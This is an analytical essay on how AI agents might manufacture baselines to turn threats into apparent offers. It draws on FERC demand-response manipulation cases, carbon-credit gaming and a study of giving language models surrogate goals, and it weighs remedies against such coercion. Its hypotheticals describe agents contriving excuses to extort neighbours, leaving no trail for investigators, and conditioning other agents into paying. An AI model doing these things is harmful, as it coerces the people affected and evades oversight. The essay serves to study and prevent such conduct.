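Companies have already changed their conduct to profit from a baseline, for example in a well-documented case from a New England electricity scheme. The grid operator paid large customers to take less power from the grid at busy times. It measured each customer's reduction against a baseline, initially the customer's average use at each hour of the day over five business days. The operator then updated the baseline daily, but left out any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut its use. A customer whose offers were accepted every day could therefore keep its first baseline indefinitely.

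FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against energy consultant Richard Silkman describes how a paper mill in Rumford, Maine, took advantage of this. (FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, regulates American electricity markets.) The mill normally produced most of its own power. On five working days in July 2007, on Silkman's advice, it turned down its generator between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. Its purchases from the grid rose from roughly 5–10 megawatts to 30–45. The extra power cost about $120,000, which Silkman told the mill it could earn back within a week.

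The mill then went back to running its generator normally, and its ordinary purchases looked like a large saving compared with the inflated baseline. It offered this "saving" almost every weekday at the lowest permitted price, so the operator nearly always accepted and the baseline hardly moved. By February 2008, the scheme had paid out $3.34 million for the mill's participation, about 28 times what the extra power had cost. About 85 per cent went to the mill and the rest to intermediaries, including Silkman's firm.

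On the same day, FERC issued another *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against Lincoln Paper and Tissue, also in Maine. Lincoln turned down a generator by about 3 megawatts during its five baseline days, which cost roughly $10,000. The scheme then paid out $445,901, about 45 times as much. FERC imposed a $5 million penalty. Lincoln later agreed to a penalty of that size without admitting or denying the allegations, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016). Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) lists penalties of $7.5 million for Silkman's firm and $1.25 million for Silkman.

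Silkman denied that this was fraud. He argued that the rules didn't forbid a customer to adjust its generator during the baseline period, and that nobody could define the mill's "normal" purchases because they varied so much from hour to hour. FERC's staff replied that the mill would have run its generator on those days if it had not been taking part in his scheme. This resembles asking whether A would have bought its water with no prospect of payment from Ben. The commissioners agreed with the staff that Silkman had committed fraud, noting that the mill had cut its generator's output only in the hours that counted toward the baseline, and at a loss. FERC could decide this without settling exactly what was normal for the mill, because no ordinary business reason explained what it did on those five days.

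Manipulation of such schemes has continued. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) settled an investigation into the industrial gas company Linde's participation in a Midwestern scheme between 2017 and 2022. Utility Dive reports that this scheme also paid for the difference between baseline and actual use. Linde and the utility that submitted its offers had to pay a combined $66.7 million for manipulating the scheme, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Orders $66.7M in Penalties and Disgorgement on Linde and NIPSCO*.

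### Evidence from carbon credits

Chemical plants could make money by preventing a harm that they could also increase. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* describes as 12,000 times more potent than carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, a factory could earn credits for destroying this gas and sell those credits to polluters elsewhere. A factory that produced more of the gas could therefore claim to have kept more of it out of the atmosphere.

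Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, examined HFC-23 projects under the Clean Development Mechanism, the part of the Kyoto Protocol that credited projects in developing countries. He found that HCFC-22 production seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules, which suggests that some of the claimed reductions were not real.

A peer-reviewed study of Russia by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015, found a clearer pattern in the production of two waste gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that production of both rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013. All the Russian projects that destroyed these gases under the treaty raised their waste to unprecedented levels once extra gas could earn extra credits.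 Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that at least two plants did so with no corresponding increase in their main product, so higher demand for refrigerants can't easily explain the rise. The credits were worth more than it cost to destroy the gas, and sometimes more than it cost to make the main product.

Like the neighbours who pay A, the buyers of these credits prevented the harmful default, since the plants destroyed the extra gas as they were paid to do. The damage came from the credits, which allowed others to emit more. Schneider called this "damaging the climate for profit", according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. The article also describes many projects that developers had begun before they saw a chance to sell credits. Those developers misreported their baseline, whereas the Russian plants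 raised theirs. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024), a campaign group, still warns that selling credits for destroying such gases may create perverse incentives.

### How far does the comparison hold?

The Rumford mill resembles an agent that builds a false record, because it behaved unusually for five days and then went back to normal. The Russian plants are more like A after buying water, because they did produce the extra gas. But neither the grid operator nor the buyers of credits faced a threat like the one Ben faces. The operator wanted to buy reductions, and its rules required it to pay whenever an offer cleared. Ben can refuse, so A's profit is less certain than the mill's.

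The incentives also differ in size. Every extra megawatt in the mill's baseline and every extra tonne of gas brought in more money. Under a ban on coercion, A only has to raise p above 5/6. Beyond that point, a worse default gives A no further advantage under the test, though it might still help to frighten Ben.

The FERC cases cover only companies that the regulator caught, so they can't establish how common manipulation was. But in January 2008 the grid operator told its customers that several participants had learned to profit from inflated baselines. The Russian study is stronger on this point because it covers every project of its kind in the country. It mainly compares plants with their own past, so other changes may have contributed to the rise, but the timing and the flat output of the main product make credits the most likely cause. The evidence suggests that people will worsen a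 baseline when doing so is easy and the reward is large. Whether AI agents would do the same depends on their training and on how closely anyone watches them.

The mill left better evidence than an AI agent might. FERC traced the expected cost of $120,000 to an email Silkman sent the mill's managers five days before the baseline period began. An agent that plans alone doesn't need to send such an email, and a principal who wants a less generous agent may only have to change a setting.

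## Can the test be protected against such changes?

FERC considered not only the paper mill's inflated purchases but also why the mill had reduced its generator's output. Whoever enforces a ban on coercion could likewise ask why A did what it did with its water. Or they could avoid that question by taking the baseline from an earlier date, from other agents' conduct or from a public register.

Any remedy must forbid A's demand for 30 after A has spent 12 on water it doesn't need. It must still permit the same demand when a rise in the market price of electricity has raised the cost of running the pump from 5 to 30, because A would then stop the pump anyway.

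### Tracing the reason back

Under Elhauge's baseline, an investigator ignores the purchase of the water, because it would have cut the principal's profit from 15 to 8 if Ben had not paid. The demand is therefore a threat. A rise in the market price is different because A did nothing to cause it, so p stays at 1 and A may ask for money.

In support, Elhauge cites a federal appeals court that in 1986 accepted only reasons "outside the control of the party seeking the modification". That rule is easier to apply than his own, but the two can differ. If the water costs only 4, A would buy it even if Ben did not exist, so Elhauge's test lets A offer to keep the pump on if Ben pays 30. The court's wording would forbid that offer because A chose to buy the water, so Ben would lose his drainage.

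Elhauge's version requires someone to value everything the principal gained from the purchase. If mains water is also more reliable than the pump, and he values that at 8, then buying it for 12 is worth 16 to him and the purchase stands. A has an incentive to claim such benefits afterwards. An investigator could insist on evidence from before the purchase, such as a record of the pump's breakdowns.

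Tracing is harder when the reason lies in A's own values. If the principal had A modified to dislike dry fields next door, an investigator can treat the modification like the water. But suppose a developer trains a hundred versions of A and sells whichever earns the most. One version happens to have this dislike, so it stops the pump unless the neighbour pays. It earns 45 from a neighbour who pays and nothing from one who refuses. If more than a third of neighbours pay, it earns more than a version that pumps for free. Nobody planned the dislike, so an investigator would find no trace of a plan in the developer's emails.

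Asking what would have happened without demands still works here in principle. If no agent could ask for payment, the version with the dislike would earn nothing, the ordinary version would earn 15, and the developer would sell the ordinary one. An investigator could check this by repeating the selection in a simulation where agents can't make demands. This would be expensive, and a second round of training might produce different agents for reasons unrelated to demands.

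Tracing also needs a limit. Language models learn from human writing, and humans may have tempers partly because being feared is useful. If an investigator went back that far, almost any stubbornness in an agent would count as contrived. A workable limit is to examine only the choices of people and companies that could share in the payments. These include A's principal and its developer, but not the people whose writing trained it. The limit would still cover a developer's choice to keep a profitable dislike it had found by accident.

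### Using an earlier date

A rule could instead set the baseline as what A would have done in the circumstances of a year ago. A had no stored water then and would have kept pumping, so its demand counts as a threat under this rule, and nobody has to find out why A bought the water.

A patient agent can wait until the year has passed. In each season that A has the water and stops the pump without asking for money, its principal gets 8 instead of 15, a loss of 7. Each later season in which Ben pays brings in 18 more than free pumping. If A has to wait two seasons, the first season of payments more than covers the loss of 14. Ben might dig his own drain while he waits, but if he doesn't, he has two wet seasons and then pays the same amount he would have paid without the delay.

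A longer delay would deter more agents, but it would also block honest warnings for longer. For example, if electricity becomes more expensive, the pump still runs under the old baseline, so A is not allowed to ask Ben for money and simply switches it off.

The obvious fix is an exception for changes since the reference date. Contract lawyers have long argued over a similar exception, because circumstances can change after a contract fixes what each side owes. Elhauge reviews several proposals. Alan Schwartz would enforce new terms after any change of circumstances. Richard Posner would require the change to make performance impossible without new terms, though he would also accept a better offer from someone else as a reason. Jason Johnston would require performance to have become unprofitable. Their rules would apply to the pump as follows.

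| Change since the reference date | Would A stop the pump? | Schwartz | Posner | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost rises from 5 to 12 | no | permits the demand | forbids it | forbids it |
| Running cost rises from 5 to 30 | yes | permits it | forbids it | permits it |
| Someone offers 25 to rent the pump for the season | yes | permits it | permits it | forbids it |

Each rule gets one case wrong. At a cost of 12, the pump still makes a profit of 8, so Schwartz's rule would allow a contrived threat. At a cost of 30, A could go on pumping at a loss, so Posner's would block an honest warning. Johnston's would block an honest warning when somebody wants to rent the pump, because pumping would still earn 15 even though renting it out would earn more. To get all three cases right, the exception would have to depend on what A would do after the change and whether A had caused it, which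 are the questions the fixed date was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Judging A by comparable agents

If 95 in 100 comparable agents run their pumps for free, the estimate of p is 0.05, Ben's shortfall is 57 and A's demand is a threat. This result depends on which agents count as comparable. A is unusual among owners of profitable pumps, but nearly all owners who already have a season's water in store stop pumping, so compared with them A's demand is an offer. The group therefore has to be defined without reference to anything A arranged for itself.

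Comparison works well when a change affects everyone, but badly when it affects only A. If the price of electricity makes all pumps in the valley unprofitable, the others will stop too, and A can point to them without disclosing its accounts. If the bearing in A's pump cracks and the repair would cost more than the season's profit, A's warning is honest, but the comparison doesn't support it because the other pumps still work.

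A group can also change its own average. More than five in six of the comparable agents would have to stop pumping for free to raise p above 5/6. A conspiracy among many small owners would be hard to start, because a single owner who buys water hoping others will follow loses 7 a season and still may not charge anybody. But a developer that supplies nine in ten of the agents could raise p that far with one update. A rule could count all of a developer's agents as one, but rival developers might still copy each other's most profitable settings until the whole market stopped pumping for free.

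### Registering a policy and giving notice

Suppose A's principal has to register what A will do by default and give a season's notice of any change. Whether A's demand is a threat or an offer after the water is bought then depends on how the default is worded. If the policy is "run the pump unless electricity makes it unprofitable", A is still expected to run the pump after the purchase, so the demand is a threat. If it is "run the pump while the greenhouses need it", A is expected to stop after the purchase, so the demand is an offer. A principal who is thinking ahead will choose the second wording.

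Notice helps even if the wording is poor. Suppose Ben can build a drain for 25 that works as well as A's pump and lasts five seasons, so it costs him 5 a season. If he has enough warning to build it, he won't pay A more than 5 a season, which only covers the cost of running the pump. A's principal would be left with 8 after buying the water, so he does better by not buying it. Notice therefore protects Ben without anyone having to prove a motive, but the protection is much weaker if he depends on something he can't replace within the notice period.

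Notice also burdens honest agents. If the running cost rises to 30 overnight and A must keep to its registered policy for another season, its principal loses 10, and Ben in effect has a temporary right to drainage. If A may stop pumping but may not ask for money until the notice expires, it will stop, and Ben will be worse off than if there were no register.

Registering policies creates a further difficulty, whether or not the policies are binding. If they are not binding, a principal can register "pump only for neighbours who pay" and go on pumping for free until he wants to make a demand. If they are binding, the same entry commits A to stopping the pump when Ben refuses, so the state has given A a very convincing way to threaten everyone in the valley. Every owner would have a reason to file such an entry as soon as the register opened. An official would have to ask whether the owner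 would have chosen that policy without the prospect of payment.

A register of binding policies could still help. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes agents that promise to cooperate only with others that have made the same promise. Agent A could register a promise of free drainage to any neighbour whose agent promises similar restraint towards A's principal. This would appeal most to people who have something to offer and something to lose.

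### Asking what payment encourages

The next remedy replaces the baseline for the individual case with a test of whether a recipient benefits from being known to accept proposals of a certain kind. A comment beneath *Implicit extortion*, a post about agents that extract money without announcing a threat, says that people are worse off if others expect them to pay extorters and better off if others expect them to pay trading partners, and suggests that this could serve as a definition. A similar idea in discussions of blackmail concerns how the other party will spend its time. If someone is known to pay blackmailers, more people will dig for his secrets, but if he is known to buy bread, more people will bake it.

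The definition classifies both pump cases correctly. If A knows that Ben pays agents that have bought unnecessary water, A will buy some and Ben will get 70 instead of 100, so this is extortion. If A knows that Ben pays when electricity becomes too expensive, A will write to him instead of switching off the pump and Ben will get 70 instead of 40, so this is trade.

A sceptical reply to the comment gives the harder case of a café that may make lattes with a little less care for customers who don't tip every day. A customer known for tipping might get better coffee, or he might teach the staff to be careless until he tips.

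Ben faces this uncertainty when he can't tell why A wants to stop the pump. Suppose he must decide in advance whether to pay every agent that claims to have a good reason, and a fraction c of them would really have one. If he always pays, he gets 70. If he never pays, he gets 40 from the agents with a real reason and 100 from the rest, because they would gain nothing by inventing one. Refusing gives him an average of 100 − 60c, so a reputation for paying benefits him if c is more than half. If 60 per cent of these proposals are honest, the definition therefore classes all of them as trade, including the 40 per cent from agents that bought water to make money out of him. This result depends on how finely someone sorts the proposals into kinds.

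It also matters whose reputation changes. In the case of the four pumps, A would have given up its cheap contract whatever Ben's own reputation. Being known to pay therefore gets Ben 70 instead of 40, and the demand counts as trade if only his reputation is varied. But if all four neighbours were known never to pay, A would have kept the contract and each neighbour would have had 100. The definition has to consider what happens if recipients in general accept.

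*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests going further and asking whether a practice harms the average agent, compared with a world where the practice does not exist. Its example is punishing people who fail to help in an emergency. To an egoist who would normally walk past, this is technically extortion, but the average person benefits from living under such a law. Buying water fails this test because it reduces the total for A's principal and Ben from 115 to 103, even when Ben pays. However, because the test uses an average, a practice that slightly benefited thousands of pump owners and ruined a few neighbours could pass.

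The incentive test still requires someone to predict how proposers would behave if recipients had a different reputation. But this prediction is about many agents, so statistics can help, and legislators can make it once for each kind of proposal. This makes the test better suited to writing rules than to judging a single letter to Ben.

### Refusing often enough

Ben can also make threats unprofitable himself, without an official baseline. Buying water for 12 is worthwhile for A only if Ben pays more than 28 per cent of the time, so A has no reason to buy it if Ben is known to pay slightly less often. He doesn't have to refuse every time, which helps because he loses 30 each time he refuses after A has bought the water.

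Refusing one demand in ten is usually not enough to make extortion unprofitable. In an example from *Implicit extortion*, an extorter demands 100 dollars ten times and can do 150 dollars' worth of harm to the victim at a cost of 500 dollars to itself. If the victim refuses once and the extorter carries out the threat, it spends 500 dollars and collects 900, for a profit of 400. The victim here has to refuse more than one demand in six to make the scheme lose money.

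How often Ben must refuse also depends on the price of the water A buys to create its excuse. If the price is w, buying the water is profitable when Ben pays with a probability above (w − 5)/25. At a price of 6, this threshold is 4 per cent, so Ben would have to refuse 96 per cent of the time.

Such a policy does the most damage when the warning is honest. At a running cost of 30, refusing 72 per cent of the time would reduce Ben's average from 70 to about 48. He could instead vary his refusals with the price. Keeping the pump on is worth 60 to him and costs A's principal 10, so a deal creates a total gain of 50. If Ben regards an even split as fair, each side should gain 25 and the price should be 35. He would always accept a demand for 30. If A demanded 50, its principal would gain 40 from a deal, but Ben would accept slightly less than 62.5 per cent of the time. The principal's expected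 gain would be just under the 25 it would get at a price of 35, so it gains nothing by asking for more. The two sides can then disagree about fairness without losing every deal, although Ben needs a fairly accurate idea of A's costs.

Some agents may not recognise that they face a threat. *Implicit extortion* considers agents trained by reinforcement learning, which repeat whatever has earned rewards. If A silently stops the pump whenever Ben's agent fails to send money, the agent may learn that paying keeps the field dry. A could even reward the payments at first, then switch to punishing non-payment once paying is a habit. The harm from being known to pay appears too slowly for the agent to connect it with its payments. The post identifies no general cure for this.

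Refusal also helps other people. If Ben turns A down, he loses his drainage, but A learns that buying water is unprofitable, which benefits all the neighbours. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that agents who expect to be victims about as often as threateners share an interest in measures against extortion, but each would like the others to bear the burden. The neighbours could deal with this by agreeing to compensate anyone who refuses.

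### Redirecting threats to something harmless

When Ben's agent refuses, A sometimes carries out its threat. A surrogate goal is meant to make that harmless to Ben. He gives his agent an extra aim that he doesn't share, such as preventing A from burning its own money, and the agent cares about this as much as it cares about the field. Stopping a profitable pump costs A's principal 15, so A can now threaten to burn 15 instead, with the same chance of being paid. If Ben's agent refuses, A burns the money and Ben's field stays dry.

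According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. The idea is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party better off whatever strategies they began with.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead. Each scenario also had a third version with a pointless threat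 that the model ought to ignore, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

The researchers sampled each model's answer 20 times per scenario to measure how often it gave in. Success meant giving in to the surrogate threat as often as the unmodified model gave in to the ordinary one. They compared three main methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
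- A three-step procedure asked the model whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response in a fresh conversation that did not mention surrogate goals.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to respond to both kinds of threat in the same way. It used 69 scenarios for training and the other 32 for testing.

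They also wrote 1,216 scenarios without threats in which the model could stop money from burning, for instance in a bush fire. A surrogate goal should not affect these choices, since Ben doesn't want his agent to spend its time saving strangers' money. The last column gives rough estimates of how much each method changed the probability that the model would step in.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Change in scenarios without threats |
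|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | poor | over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | poor | a little over 5 |
| Three-step procedure | close second | 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Fine-tuning | best | about 9 |

The three-step procedure looks like the best compromise, and Oesterheld and colleagues favour it. It had little or no effect on the models' general ability, whereas the simple prompt substantially lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions. The procedure often failed with GPT-3.5, which declined to rewrite so many threats that the researchers got answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

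These results show that a model can follow the surrogate goal in simple cases. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were already old when the paper appeared. Some at first refused to give in to any threat, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore adjusted the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour. The models could only give in or refuse. Nobody tested whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and redirect its threat, and the goal can't protect anyone unless that happens. The Center on Long-Term Risk also warns that AI systems, or the people overseeing them, may make commitments that rule out such arrangements.

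A surrogate goal would not protect Ben after A has bought its water. A's principal now saves 5 by stopping the pump, so stopping is no longer a sacrifice that A could replace with burning money. After a refusal, A could keep Ben's field dry only by spending 5 on pumping without payment, which it has no reason to do.

Surrogate goals also pose a problem for the predictive test, which measures Ben's welfare by his own values. He loses nothing if A burns its own money, so the test classes "pay 30 or I burn 15" as an offer. But his agent might still pay, so a ban that allowed such proposals would give A a lawful way to take Ben's money. The rule should therefore count as a loss whatever Ben built his agent to treat as one. A could then not lawfully threaten either Ben's own interests or the surrogate goal, and the surrogate goal would be a precaution against agents that break the rule.

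### Combining the remedies

Some of these remedies make up for each other's weaknesses. A register is dangerous if it binds agents to carry out threats, but useful as a dated record of their plans and costs. An investigator who wants to know why A bought water can compare the purchase with what its principal filed the previous year. Comparison with similar agents can settle the easy cases. If owners who use other developers' agents have also stopped pumping, A's warning is probably honest. If they haven't, A can still show that its bearing cracked.

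A notice requirement works best when it applies only to changes that A chooses to make. A would have to announce that it was buying water, which would give Ben time to build his drain, but it could warn him at once about a jump in the price of electricity. An earlier reference date is most useful for deciding who has the burden of proof. A would have to justify any change from the past two years, while older changes would stand unless Ben had evidence against them.

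Official penalties are more effective when recipients sometimes refuse. If Ben always pays, buying water earns A's principal an extra 18. A regulator that catches half of such purchases would need a fine of more than 36 to deter the principal. If Ben is known to pay half the time, the expected gain falls to 5.5, and a fine of just over 11 is enough.
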